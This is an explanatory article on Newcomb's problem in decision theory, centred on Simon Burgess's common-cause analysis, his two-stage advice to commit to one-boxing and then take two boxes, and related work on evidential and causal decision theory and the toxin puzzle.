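# Simon Burgess on conditional evidence and common causes in Newcomb's problem

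## Newcomb's problem and the idea of a common cause

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. A person must decide which boxes of money to take, the contents depend on a prediction of that decision, and two plausible principles of reasoning lead to opposite answers. William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend, the mathematician David Kruskal, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", and philosophers have argued over it since. The philosopher Simon Burgess has proposed a resolution based on the idea that the choice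 and the prediction may have a common cause, such as an earlier state of the chooser's brain.

In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and cares only about getting as much money as possible.

The order of events matters. Some time before the choice, a predictor gathers information about the chooser. In Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a demon scans the chooser's brain the night before, without the chooser's knowledge. The predictor then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts one-boxing, and leaves the box empty if it predicts two-boxing. After that, nobody touches the contents, and the chooser makes a choice. The chooser knows these rules and that the predictor has almost always been right about other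 people, but does not know what the prediction was.

| | Prediction: one-boxing | Prediction: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **One-boxing** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Two-boxing** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The case for each choice

One option *dominates* another if it does better in every state of the world. Here the states are the two possible predictions, and two-boxing dominates one-boxing because it pays $1,000 more whichever prediction was made, as the table's columns show.

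Dominance reasoning is reliable only when the states are independent of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates how it can otherwise fail with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to treat passing and failing as fixed when studying changes her chance of passing. The dispute over Newcomb's problem is largely about what "independent" should mean. The states in that problem are causally independent of the acts, because the chooser cannot affect the prediction, but they are not *probabilistically* independent, because learning which act the chooser performs changes how likely each prediction is.

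Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. It weights each outcome by its probability given the act. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, about one-boxers and two-boxers alike. Then:

- One-boxing is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Two-boxing is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

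On these figures one-boxing wins by almost $800,000, and it would still win with a far less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000*p*, and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000(1 − *p*) + 1,000*p*, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*. One-boxing is therefore worth more when 2,000,000*p* is greater than 1,001,000, which means the predictor has to be right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. If the predictor is more accurate about one kind of chooser than the other, one-boxing is worth more when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than one in a thousand, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The evidential argument therefore requires only a slight correlation between choice and prediction, as long as the large prize is much bigger than the small one.

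Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. In Newcomb's problem, the act cannot influence what is in the opaque box. Let *q* be the chooser's probability that the million is there. One-boxing is then worth 1,000,000*q*, and two-boxing is worth 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*), which equals 1,000,000*q* + 1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*. The predictor's accuracy does not appear in either calculation, so a committed causal theorist would still take both boxes even if the predictor were perfect.

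Robert Stalnaker (1980) gave an early version of the causal calculation in *Letter to David Lewis*, written in May 1972. He accepted that an act can be evidence for a desirable state without contributing to it, but wrote that "only an ostrich would count this as any sort of reason" to perform the act. He also drew the odd-sounding conclusion that someone who has just taken both boxes should bet that the million is missing, while someone who has just taken one should bet that it is there. In Stalnaker's view the chooser has no cause for regret, since choosing otherwise would have changed the fair betting odds but not whether the million was there.

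Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the causal case with a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and signals which choice would pay better. The friend will signal two-boxing whether the box is empty or full, because taking both boxes yields an extra $1,000 either way. The chooser therefore knows the advice in advance and, the argument goes, may as well follow it even if there is no friend. A companion exercise also challenges EDT. The demon threatens to reveal the contents unless the chooser pays £100,000. A chooser who sees the contents will take both boxes, since doing so then clearly adds $1,000. If the fee is treated as dollars and the demon is 90 per cent accurate, EDT values refusing to pay at about $101,000, and paying and then one-boxing at $800,000. A follower of EDT should therefore pay a large sum to avoid learning something relevant to the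 choice.

One-boxers respond that most people who took one box got $1,000,000, while most who took both got $1,000. Causal theorists reply that the two groups were offered boxes with different contents. Schwarz points out that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but nobody gets rich by flying business class. On this reading, the typical one-boxer could have taken $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000. Whether this reply is adequate depends on what one thinks a choice is for, which further calculation can't settle.

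Opinion has stayed divided for half a century. Nozick reported in 1969 that people "divide almost evenly", while most of the readers who sent letters to Martin Gardner, who wrote about the puzzle in *Scientific American*, favoured one box, according to Slate. Professional philosophers lean towards two. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 39.0 per cent of the 1,071 who gave an answer chose two boxes and 31.2 per cent chose one, with most of the rest choosing some other response. Another 714 respondents skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer. The gap is much wider among decision theorists, at 73 per cent for two boxes and 21 per cent for one, according to a breakdown of the same survey, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. That group has only 48 people, though, and their preference may partly reflect habits passed on within the field.

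### Correlation without influence

Both camps agree that the act and the prediction are correlated and that, in the standard version, the act does not cause the prediction. The correlation still needs an explanation, and the natural candidate is a *common cause*, an earlier state that produces both the choice and the prediction.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach set out the general idea in a book published in 1956, after his death. His principle is that if two events occur together more often than they would by chance, and neither causes the other, some earlier event causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe. The leading man and the leading lady eat at the same restaurants. On one night in ten the food is tainted, and each then has an 80 per cent chance of falling ill. On other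 nights each has a 10 per cent chance. Overall, the leading man is ill on 17 per cent of nights, but on nights when the leading lady is ill, the figure rises to about 43 per cent, because her illness is a sign of tainted food.

Suppose someone already knows that the food was tainted. The leading man's chance of illness is then 80 per cent, and it stays at 80 per cent if they learn that the leading lady is ill. Reichenbach called this *screening off*. A known fact screens off one event from another if, given that fact, learning of the first event does not change the probability of the second. In symbols, C screens off A from B when P(B | A and C) = P(B | C). The two illnesses are therefore correlated only for someone who does not know about the food. Despite the correlation, curing the leading lady would not help the leading man.

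The example that brought common causes into the debate over Newcomb's problem comes from medicine. By the 1950s researchers had found that lung cancer was far more common among cigarette smokers than non-smokers. R. A. Fisher, the statistician and geneticist, objected that this association did not prove that smoking caused the disease. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking*, a pair of letters to the *British Medical Journal*, Fisher (1957) suggested that an early, undetected stage of cancer might lead people to smoke, or that smoking and cancer might be "both influenced by a common cause, in this case the individual genotype". He was not persuaded by the finding that people who gave up smoking fared like non-smokers or light smokers, since he thought that any theory that explained the main association would explain that too.

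A year later, in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, Fisher (1958) reported that 12 of 51 pairs of identical German twins differed distinctly in their smoking habits, compared with 16 of 31 fraternal pairs. He concluded that genes considerably influence who smokes. But a common cause requires the *same* genes to bring on lung cancer too, which the twin figures don't show. Fisher inferred that link from the general expectation that genetically different groups would differ in their cancer rates. Smoking does cause lung cancer, and *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) treats Fisher's position as a case study in error by a brilliant statistician.

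Philosophers kept the false hypothesis because it makes a clean test case. Suppose Fisher had been right that a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and cancer, and that smoking itself is harmless. Should someone who enjoys smoking give it up? Schwarz's toy model sets the value of smoking without cancer at 1, abstaining without cancer at 0, smoking with cancer at −9 and abstaining with cancer at −10. Let the probability of cancer be 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining. EDT in its simple form weights each outcome by its probability given the act. This makes smoking worth −7 and abstaining −2, so EDT implies that one should abstain. Yet smoking adds 1 whether or not the gene is present. To most people it seems absurd to give up a harmless pleasure to avoid a bad sign. Stalnaker had already discussed a smoker's dilemma alongside Newcomb's problem in his letter to Lewis, with a smoker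 who thought Fisher's sort of explanation and the ordinary one equally likely.

Some defenders of EDT accept the common cause but deny the absurd conclusion. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober note that Eells's 1982 defense of EDT assumed that the common cause screens off its two effects from each other, and they defend EDT without that assumption. So someone can appeal to common causes without accepting causal decision theory.

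### From brain state to prediction and choice

Newcomb's problem fits the same pattern. One causal chain runs from the chooser's brain state at some time before the prediction, through the predictor's scan and the prediction, to the contents of the opaque box. Another runs from the same brain state, through the chooser's deliberation, to the choice. The choice does not affect what is in the box. The brain state corresponds to the gene in Fisher's hypothesis, taking both boxes corresponds to smoking, and finding the opaque box empty corresponds to cancer.

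This structure can produce the full 90 per cent accuracy, as an invented population of 100 choosers shows. Fifty are in a state that inclines them to one-box, and fifty are in a state that inclines them to two-box. The predictor reads each person's state without error and fills the box accordingly. In each group, 45 people act as inclined and 5 do the opposite.

| Earlier state | Choice | People | Each receives |
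|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined to one-boxing | One-boxing | 45 | $1,000,000 |
| Inclined to one-boxing | Two-boxing | 5 | $1,001,000 |
| Inclined to two-boxing | One-boxing | 5 | $0 |
| Inclined to two-boxing | Two-boxing | 45 | $1,000 |

The predictor is right about 90 of the 100 people. The fifty one-boxers average $900,000 and the fifty two-boxers average $101,000, matching the evidential figures above. But among people who share an earlier state, the two-boxers always get $1,000 more. The state screens off the choice from the contents, so once the state is known, the choice provides no further evidence about the million. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison across a whole population favors one option while the comparison within every subgroup favors the other.

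The chooser, however, does not know which group they belong to. Their choice still gives them evidence about this, so an evidentialist can accept every line of the table and still take one box. The causal picture sharpens the dispute to whether someone who is still deliberating should count the evidence that an act would provide if they performed it.

Burgess takes up that question in two papers in the journal *Synthese*. In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) analyses the puzzle as a type of common cause problem. He separates expected outcomes based on evidence the chooser has from those based on evidence that would exist only after the act. He defends two-boxing, but gives different advice to anyone the predictor has not yet examined. His stated aims in *Newcomb’s problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012, first published online in September 2010) are to help re-establish the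 problem's legitimacy against philosophers who doubt it, to correct what he sees as subtly flawed assumptions about evidence that is conditional on taking a particular option, and to show a similarity with the toxin puzzle, another case in which a person can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it.

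## Why Burgess says the evidence favours taking both boxes

In his 2004 paper, Burgess accepts that in a common cause problem, someone who takes the dominated option can expect a better outcome than someone who takes the dominant one. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. He disputes only whether these figures should guide someone who has not yet chosen.

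### Two kinds of expected outcome

Burgess calls figures like these *conditional evidence expected outcomes*. The $900,000 is conditional on evidence that the chooser has taken one box, and the $101,000 is conditional on evidence that the chooser has taken both. Nobody has either piece of evidence while the chooser is still deliberating, and at most one will ever be available.

A *conventional conditional expected outcome* is also the expected outcome of an act, but it uses only evidence the chooser has now. The chooser supposes that they take one box, or both, and calculates the payoff from their current opinion about what is in the opaque box. Burgess holds that this calculation favours the dominant option whatever the chooser could know while deliberating. Dominance and expected value then agree, and he concludes that the evidence "unequivocally supports two-boxing".

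In the 2012 paper, Burgess used the distinction to criticise most earlier analyses, which he thinks make flawed assumptions about such evidence. He also stresses that a chooser's unconditional probabilities, whether explicit or not, must be consistent at all times. These are probabilities that presuppose no particular act, such as the chooser's overall probability that the million is in the box. The mistake he has in mind seems to be assessing one option as if the million were probably there and the other as if it were probably missing.

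Some illustrative numbers, which are not Burgess's own, show what consistency requires. Let P(million | one box) be 0.9 and P(million | two boxes) be 0.1, and let *x* be the chooser's probability, at some moment in deliberation, of one-boxing. Then:

P(million) = 0.9*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*)

One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 times this probability, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

| *x* | P(million) | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
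|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | $860,000 | $861,000 |
| 1 | 0.90 | $900,000 | $901,000 |

A chooser who starts to lean towards one-boxing has reason to be more hopeful, since the leaning is a sign of the kind of brain state that the predictor rewards. But this raises the value of both options equally, so two-boxing is still worth $1,000 more. The evidential comparison uses $900,000 from the bottom row, which is the value of one-boxing for someone certain to one-box, and $101,000 from the top row, which is the value of two-boxing for someone certain to two-box, but no chooser is ever in both positions at once.

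### Why set aside the 0.9 and the 0.1?

An evidentialist can reasonably reply that the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 all belong to a single consistent set of opinions. An undecided chooser can give a probability of 0.45 to taking one box and getting the million, 0.05 to taking one box and getting nothing, 0.05 to taking both with the million there, and 0.45 to taking both with it missing. The chooser already has the conditional probabilities, which affect which bets are fair, and only the fact of having one-boxed is hypothetical. For example, 90 cents is a fair price, before the choice, for a ticket that pays a dollar if the million is there and is fully refunded if the chooser takes both boxes. Consistency alone therefore does not show that EDT is mistaken.

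The evidentialist can add that each row of the table describes a state of mind that the choice will end. After the choice, *x* is 1 if the chooser took one box and 0 if they took both. Someone who compares the options at *x* = 0.5 is therefore valuing each as if the chooser would still be undecided after choosing.

Burgess also can't exclude evidence just because it depends on the act. Suppose the student who thinks studying is pointless, because she will either pass or fail, has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 30 per cent chance if she doesn't. If she thinks she is equally likely to do either, her overall chance is 60 per cent. If she used that figure for both options, as the table uses a single probability for the million, studying would look like a waste of effort. She obviously ought to take into account the evidence that she studied, even though she would have it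 only if she did study.

The student's case differs from the chooser's in the direction of causation. In a passage from the 2004 paper that Johnson (2025) quotes in the slides *Newcomb's Paradox*, Burgess says that the causal relationships in common cause problems are "opposite in direction" to those behind the conditional probabilities often used to calculate conventional expected outcomes. Studying helps to cause passing, so the student's 90 per cent goes from cause to effect. To infer the million from one-boxing, the chooser must instead reason back from the choice to an earlier brain state, then forward to the prediction. A conventional calculation can therefore use the student's 90 per cent and leave out the chooser's.

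That still does not explain why the direction should matter to someone who only wants to be rich. The literature has two main answers, one about self-knowledge and one about causal influence.

### Self-knowledge and the tickle defence

Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, argued that a sufficiently reflective evidentialist would still take both boxes. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, introduces their argument with a tickle that the chooser feels in the left little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once the chooser has checked for the tickle, their choice gives them no further evidence about the box. The tickle screens off the choice, so EDT agrees with CDT. The same would be true of the 100 choosers described above if they learned their own earlier states.

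Some kinds of self-knowledge are easy to get. Ian Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a game called Bluecomb, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people also tended to one-box, a stranger who could not see a player's eyes would treat one-boxing as a sign of the million. The player already knows their own eye colour, so their choice gives them no such evidence, and EDT implies two-boxing. Wells then imagines a predictor who scans for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, and few people could say whether they have a property like that.

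Eells thought that rational choosers can always use knowledge of their own beliefs and desires as a substitute, which he called a *metatickle*. He assumed that the common cause affects a rational person's choice only through those beliefs and desires. If so, anyone who knows them already knows whatever the act could reveal. Jeffrey's version relied on the beliefs and desires a person has at the end of deliberation, since the person acts on these.

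It is harder to show that deliberation gets the chooser to that point. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modelled an evidentialist who becomes more likely to choose whichever act currently has the higher evidential value. If the conditional probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1, as in the table, *x* climbs towards 1 and the chooser takes one box, so a tickle defence does not follow from those numbers. Skyrms then supposed, in the spirit of Eells, that the gap between the two conditional probabilities shrinks to zero as the chooser nears certainty about either act.

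Even this does not reliably lead to two-boxing. With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher evidential value until the gap falls to 0.001. If the gap follows an invented formula, 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), it is 0.8 when *x* is 0.5 and falls to 0.001 when *x* is about 0.9997. Two-boxing looks better if the chooser moves past that point towards one-boxing, but one-boxing looks better again if they move back, so they end up almost sure of taking one box but never quite settled. On this formula, only people who start out more than 99.97 per cent sure of two-boxing become certain of it.

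As a repair, Huttegger proposes that a chooser shouldn't stop deliberating just because the two options momentarily have equal value, since the act may still be evidence about what is in the box. In Huttegger's model, the two conditional probabilities keep converging throughout deliberation. A chooser may lean towards taking one box at first but ends up certain of taking both. Eells had offered a different repair, in which the chooser's sense of urgency also shapes deliberation. Huttegger objects that this replaces EDT with a new theory instead of reconciling it with CDT.

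The repair works only if the chooser's self-knowledge is good enough. As Huttegger acknowledges, it can fail if the chooser believes that hidden factors influence the choice and that the predictor knows about them. Huttegger considers this position peculiar, because such a chooser does not expect to act purely on their own reasons. But it is close to the usual story, in which a brain scan detects something the chooser doesn't know. David Lewis, a leading causal theorist, objected along similar lines that decision theory should also serve people who know themselves imperfectly. *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* (2009) argues instead that a chooser with full self-knowledge no longer believes the conditional probabilities that define Newcomb's problem, so the defence "only solves the problem by dismissing it".

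Burgess does not appear to rely on a tickle. He claims that two-boxing has the better conventional expected outcome whatever the chooser knows while deliberating, even if they are undecided and know little about their own inclinations. He also accepts that one-boxers can expect to do well, whereas a successful tickle leaves the chooser expecting the same contents whichever act they perform. He does not assume that the predictor cannot foresee how the chooser will reason after the scan.

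### Causal influence

The calculation Burgess recommends gives the same results here as CDT. As Huttegger describes it, CDT uses the unconditional probability of each state, where a state includes all the relevant causal facts. The table uses the unconditional probability of the million, so each of its rows is also a causal calculation. In effect, Burgess gives the evidentialist the same answer a causal theorist would, which is that the chooser should set aside the 0.9 and the 0.1 because taking one box does not cause the million to be there.

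Wells classifies Burgess differently, listing his 2004 paper in a footnote with work by Jeffrey, Eells and Huw Price as attempts to reconcile EDT with two-boxing. For criticism of these attempts, the footnote refers readers to a 1999 book by the causal theorist James Joyce. The classification fits Burgess's language, since he says the evidence favours two-boxing, but it fits his calculation less well. Eells keeps the evidential rule and argues that reflection changes the chooser's probabilities, while Burgess keeps the probabilities fixed and argues about which ones to use. Joyce's book also predates Burgess's paper, which cites it. The book's criticisms of the earlier attempts may also apply to Burgess, but showing this would need a separate argument.

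Burgess's emphasis on what a chooser knows *now* suggests another possible basis for his view. The philosopher Frank Ramsey held that a present choice is "irrelevant to any past event" for the person making it, although it may be a sign of the past to other people, or to the same person later. As Huttegger notes, this too would make EDT agree with CDT in Newcomb's problem. But taken strictly, Ramsey's thesis implies that choosers should never have had different probabilities for the million given each act. Burgess accepts the different expectations and objects only that they rest on evidence the chooser does not yet have. His position is probably best understood as a causal calculation that he describes in terms of evidence because he holds something like Ramsey's idea.

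A committed evidentialist may see all this as a restatement of CDT. Wells offers an argument that does not start from CDT, using a game called Newcomb Coin Toss. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box, so paying looks senseless. After the coin toss, a predictor forecasts whether the player will pay and then sets a light:

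- If the box holds the check and the forecast is that the player will take it for free, the light is on.
- If the box holds the invoice and the forecast is that the player will pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, a second coin toss decides.

Before choosing, the player can look at the light at no cost, or pay $2,000 to avoid seeing it.

Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on, paying for the box guarantees that the check is inside, for a net gain of $3,000. Taking the box for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the invoice and is worth about $2,667. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free is worth −$4,000. An evidentialist who looks will therefore pay either way and lose $2,000 on average. The evidentialist foresees this, so they pay $2,000 not to look, take the box for free, and end up losing $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks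 at the light, takes the box for free whatever it shows, and gains $1,000 on average.

In the original problem, causal theorists can say that the predictor gave one-boxers better boxes. Evidentialists have no such excuse here, because a fair coin determined what went in everyone's box. The case isn't decisive, since an evidentialist who could bind their own later choice would look at the light and still take the box for free. But it gives Burgess some of the support he needs, because it shows that people can lose money by treating their own act as news about something already settled.

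### Whether both sides are solving the same problem

Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Let *y* be the choice and *g* the prediction. One-boxers factor the joint probability as P(*g* | *y*)P(*y*), where the predictor's accuracy fixes P(*g* | *y*) and the chooser sets P(*y*). Two-boxers factor it as P(*y* | *g*)P(*g*), where the predictor sets P(*g*) and the chooser sets P(*y* | *g*) to be the same for every prediction.

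These assumptions conflict. If the predictor is 90 per cent accurate about each choice and *x* is 0.5, the probability of one-boxing is 0.9 given a prediction of one-boxing and 0.1 given a prediction of two-boxing. The choice therefore isn't independent of the prediction, although the two-boxer's model requires it to be. It becomes independent only if the chooser is certain to take a particular option. Because the conflict arises for almost any level of accuracy, Wolpert and Benford conclude that accuracy is irrelevant and that the usual statement of the problem doesn't specify which game is being played.

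By Wolpert and Benford's standards, the table above mixes the two games. It uses the predictor's fixed accuracy to find the probability of the million, then compares the acts as if the million were independent of them. A defender of Burgess can reply that a model with only two variables leaves out the common cause. If *b* is the earlier brain state, the joint probability of *b*, *g* and *y* is P(*b*)P(*g* | *b*)P(*y* | *b*). Choice and prediction are then correlated overall but independent once *b* is known, as they are among the 100 choosers, so there is no contradiction. Wolpert and Benford are still partly right, because the 90 per cent figure describes how people in the example actually choose and need not hold if they all start choosing differently. If all 100 took the two-boxer's advice, the predictor would be right about only 50 of them.

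Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, analyses a larger model that includes the decision theory a person follows. That theory can affect both the act and the prediction, but the act can't affect the prediction. Sjölander asks which theory would produce the highest average payoff if a policymaker could get everyone to adopt it, assuming that people's beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to imply one-boxing. CDT does better only if switching people from EDT to CDT raises the probability of a two-boxing prediction by less than the ratio of the small prize to the large one, which is 0.001 here. If the switch has no effect on predictions, people average $1,000 more under CDT. If it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, they average $900,000 under EDT and $101,000 under CDT.

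The evidential figures are thus also the *effects* of following one theory or the other. This is compatible with Burgess's argument for two-boxing, because the policymaker acts before the predictor does, and the argument concerns people the predictor has already examined. For them, taking both boxes still adds $1,000 in Sjölander's model.

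## Committing to one box before the prediction is made

Burgess divides Newcomb's problem into two stages. The *first stage* is the time before the predictor gains the information used for the prediction, and the *second stage* is the time after. In a sentence Johnson quotes from the 2004 paper, Burgess tells people in the first stage that "you should commit yourself to one-boxing" and people in the second that "you should two-box".

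Both pieces of advice assume that an earlier brain state causes both the prediction and the choice. In the second stage that brain state is in the past, so the chooser can't change it, but in the first stage it is still to come. *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion* (Peter Slezak, 2005) quotes Burgess calling Newcomb's problem "a distinctive kind of common cause problem" for this reason. The smoker in Fisher's hypothesis cannot choose their genes, but someone in the first stage can shape their later brain state by committing to one-boxing. A causal theorist can accept this advice, because a commitment made before the scan can help cause the million to be in the box.

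Burgess thinks the first stage matters most because it affects far more money than the second. For example, if a commitment raises the chance of the million from 0.1 to 0.9, it is worth 0.8 × $1,000,000, or $800,000, while the later choice between one box and two affects only $1,000. For someone who was already as likely as not to one-box, raising the chance from 0.5 to 0.9 is still worth $400,000. Burgess wrote in 2004 that "the riches are reserved for those who are prepared", and that anyone who reaches the second stage without a commitment has "been a bad boy scout". In the 2012 paper, he says that the decisions affecting "the vast bulk of the money on offer" all occur in the first stage, so the second-stage advice is irrelevant for practical purposes.

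### Not knowing whether the predictor has looked

A person may not know which stage they are in, since the predictor could scan them in their sleep. If *s* is the probability that the predictor has not yet scanned them, committing to one box now gives up $1,000 for certain and adds *s* × $800,000 to the expected payoff. The commitment is worthwhile if *s* is greater than 1,000 ÷ 800,000, or 0.125 per cent. If it only raised the chance of the million from 0.1 to 0.2, the threshold would be 1 per cent. On the first set of numbers, Burgess's advice to take both boxes applies only to people who are more than 99.875 per cent sure that the predictor has finished scanning them.

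Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb’s paradox*, also derives a threshold from uncertainty about the order of events, but here the chooser is unsure what will happen after the choice. The predictor fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and then the chooser chooses. The chooser believes that, with probability *p*, the predictor will see the choice and reset the box to match it. One-boxing therefore adds an expected *p* × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so a risk-neutral chooser should take one box if *p* is at least 0.1 per cent. The predictor also knows *p*, so it can work out the choice in advance and never makes a mistake. A chooser therefore gets $1,000,000 if *p* is above the threshold and $1,000 if it is below.

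For choosers who are not neutral about risk, the threshold depends on whether the million is in the box to begin with. Suppose someone values money in proportion to its square root. They should one-box if *p* is at least about 3.2 per cent when the box starts out empty, but about 0.05 per cent is enough when it starts out full.

Weber's chooser doesn't need to make a commitment, because the act itself may affect the box. Burgess's chooser influences the prediction through a commitment and must act on it later, when the extra $1,000 is available. In the standard problem *p* is zero, since nobody changes the contents after the prediction, and Weber's calculation then favours two-boxing, as Burgess's does. A chooser with a higher *p* doubts the rules, so Weber's result doesn't settle what to do if the rules are true.

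An example from the philosopher John Broome, which Weber also discusses, is closer to Burgess's two stages. A government can expand the money supply or leave it alone:

| | Public expects no expansion | Public expects expansion |
|---|---|---|
| **Government does not expand** | No change (second best) | Recession (worst) |
| **Government expands** | Higher employment (best) | Inflation (third best) |

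The ranking matches the four payoffs in Newcomb's problem. Whatever the public expects, the government does better by expanding. The public foresees this, so the result is inflation. The government would do better if it could commit in advance to not expanding, but once the public believed the commitment, the government would have a reason to break it.

### The toxin puzzle

The philosopher Gregory Kavka described a purer case of this difficulty in 1983. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The billionaire will pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you intend to drink it the following afternoon. You do not have to drink it. If you succeed in forming the intention, the money will be in your account hours before you would drink the toxin.

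Burgess holds that the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem both show that you can have a reason to intend an act without having a reason to perform it. He credits the philosopher Andy Egan with noticing the similarity. Intending to drink the toxin would earn you a million dollars, but drinking it would gain you nothing and make you ill for a day. Likewise, committing to one-boxing may be worth $800,000, but actually one-boxing forgoes $1,000.

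Having a reason to intend something doesn't guarantee that you can intend it. Most philosophers think that an ordinary rational person could not win the billionaire's prize just by deciding to drink, according to Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*. They disagree about what stands in the way:

- Kavka thought that you cannot intend to do something if you believe you will have no good reason to do it.
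- Alfred Mele thinks the obstacle is the belief that you will not even try.
- Rudy-Hiller thinks it is the belief that you will have no motive that could explain your doing it.

Someone in the first stage who plans to follow Burgess's second-stage advice seems to face all three obstacles. They believe that they will have no good reason to take only one box, that they will not try to, and that nothing will lead them to do so.

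Mele objects to Kavka's account with the case of Ted, who is cursed to drink any toxin he comes across and controls only whether he drinks it intentionally. Ted's intentions also last until he has a sufficient reason to drop them. He can win the prize because he will drink the toxin anyway, and so will have no reason to change his mind. But this does not help Burgess's chooser, because the extra $1,000 will give them a reason to change their mind.

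Another philosopher, David Gauthier, thinks that anyone who forms the intention to drink then has a reason to drink, because drinking is part of the best course of action open to them. He assumes that nobody can form the intention and then not drink. If Gauthier is right, a committed one-boxer has a reason to take one box even in the second stage. Burgess can't use this solution without giving up his moral.

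Newcomb's problem is easier than Kavka's toxin puzzle in one respect. Kavka bars devices such as making a promise, seeing a hypnotist or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink the toxin, but the usual versions of Newcomb's problem don't mention them. In the first stage, someone could sign a contract to pay a friend $2,000 if they take both boxes. Two-boxing would then leave them $1,000 worse off than one-boxing, whatever the opaque box contained, so they could sincerely intend to take one. But the contract gives them a reason to one-box, so they no longer have a reason to intend an act without a reason to perform it.

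### Does the advice amount to a trick?

Slezak thinks Burgess wants people to commit to one box, secure the million and then take both. He calls this "a futile attempt to outwit the Predictor". A reliable predictor would foresee the change of mind as well as the commitment. Slezak compares the attempt to the story W. Somerset Maugham told about a servant who meets Death in Baghdad and flees to Samarra, where Death has an appointment with him that night.

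Slezak also objects to the idea that an earlier brain state is the common cause. If the brain state is the decision itself, it comes too late to cause the prediction, unless causes can work backwards in time. If it is an earlier state, the person might still decide differently, and Slezak thinks the story does not allow the predictor to rely on a state that could mislead it. This objection is weaker, because a predictor who is right 90 per cent of the time can rely on a state that usually, but not always, leads to a certain decision. Among the 100 choosers described earlier, for example, ten acted against their inclination.

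In his 2012 paper, Burgess replied that he does not recommend trying to trick the predictor, and that his argument allows that the predictor may foresee what people will think in the second stage. The philosopher J. L. Mackie had described such a trick in 1977, writing that if the predictor could be fooled, it would be best to be someone who intends to take one box and changes their mind at the last minute. Burgess's advice differs because he is telling people at each of two points in the story what to do from there.

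The reply answers the charge of trickery, but it makes the underlying difficulty worse. A predictor who can foresee second-stage thinking can also foresee that someone persuaded by Burgess's second-stage advice will take both boxes. Let *c* be the probability that a person who commits to one-boxing will go through with it, and suppose the predictor is 90 per cent accurate about what people finally do. Then:

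P(million) = 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) = 0.1 + 0.8*c*

Expected payoff = $1,000,000 × P(million) + $1,000 × (1 − *c*) = $101,000 + $799,000*c*

A commitment that is certain to last gives an expected payoff of $900,000, and one with an even chance of lasting gives $500,500. One that is certain to collapse gives $101,000, the same as never making it. Each half of Burgess's advice may be right for the people it addresses, but nobody can get the full benefit of the first half while planning to follow the second. To get that benefit, a person must become someone who will take one box when, according to Burgess, they have no reason to. The toxin puzzle's moral is consistent with this, but it doesn't explain how a person could do it just by deciding to.

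### Dispositions and binding

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who gave an influential early defence of CDT in 1978, accept this consequence. They think that taking both boxes is rational, but that a rational person who has the opportunity beforehand should adopt a disposition to take only the opaque box. This disposition must be stable enough for the person to act on it when the time comes. In their view, the predictor rewards predicted irrationality. Slezak objects that if irrationality brings such rewards, it must be rational to act that way. Gibbard and Harper can reply that the predictor awards the million for the disposition it detected, and that the later act adds nothing to the reward.

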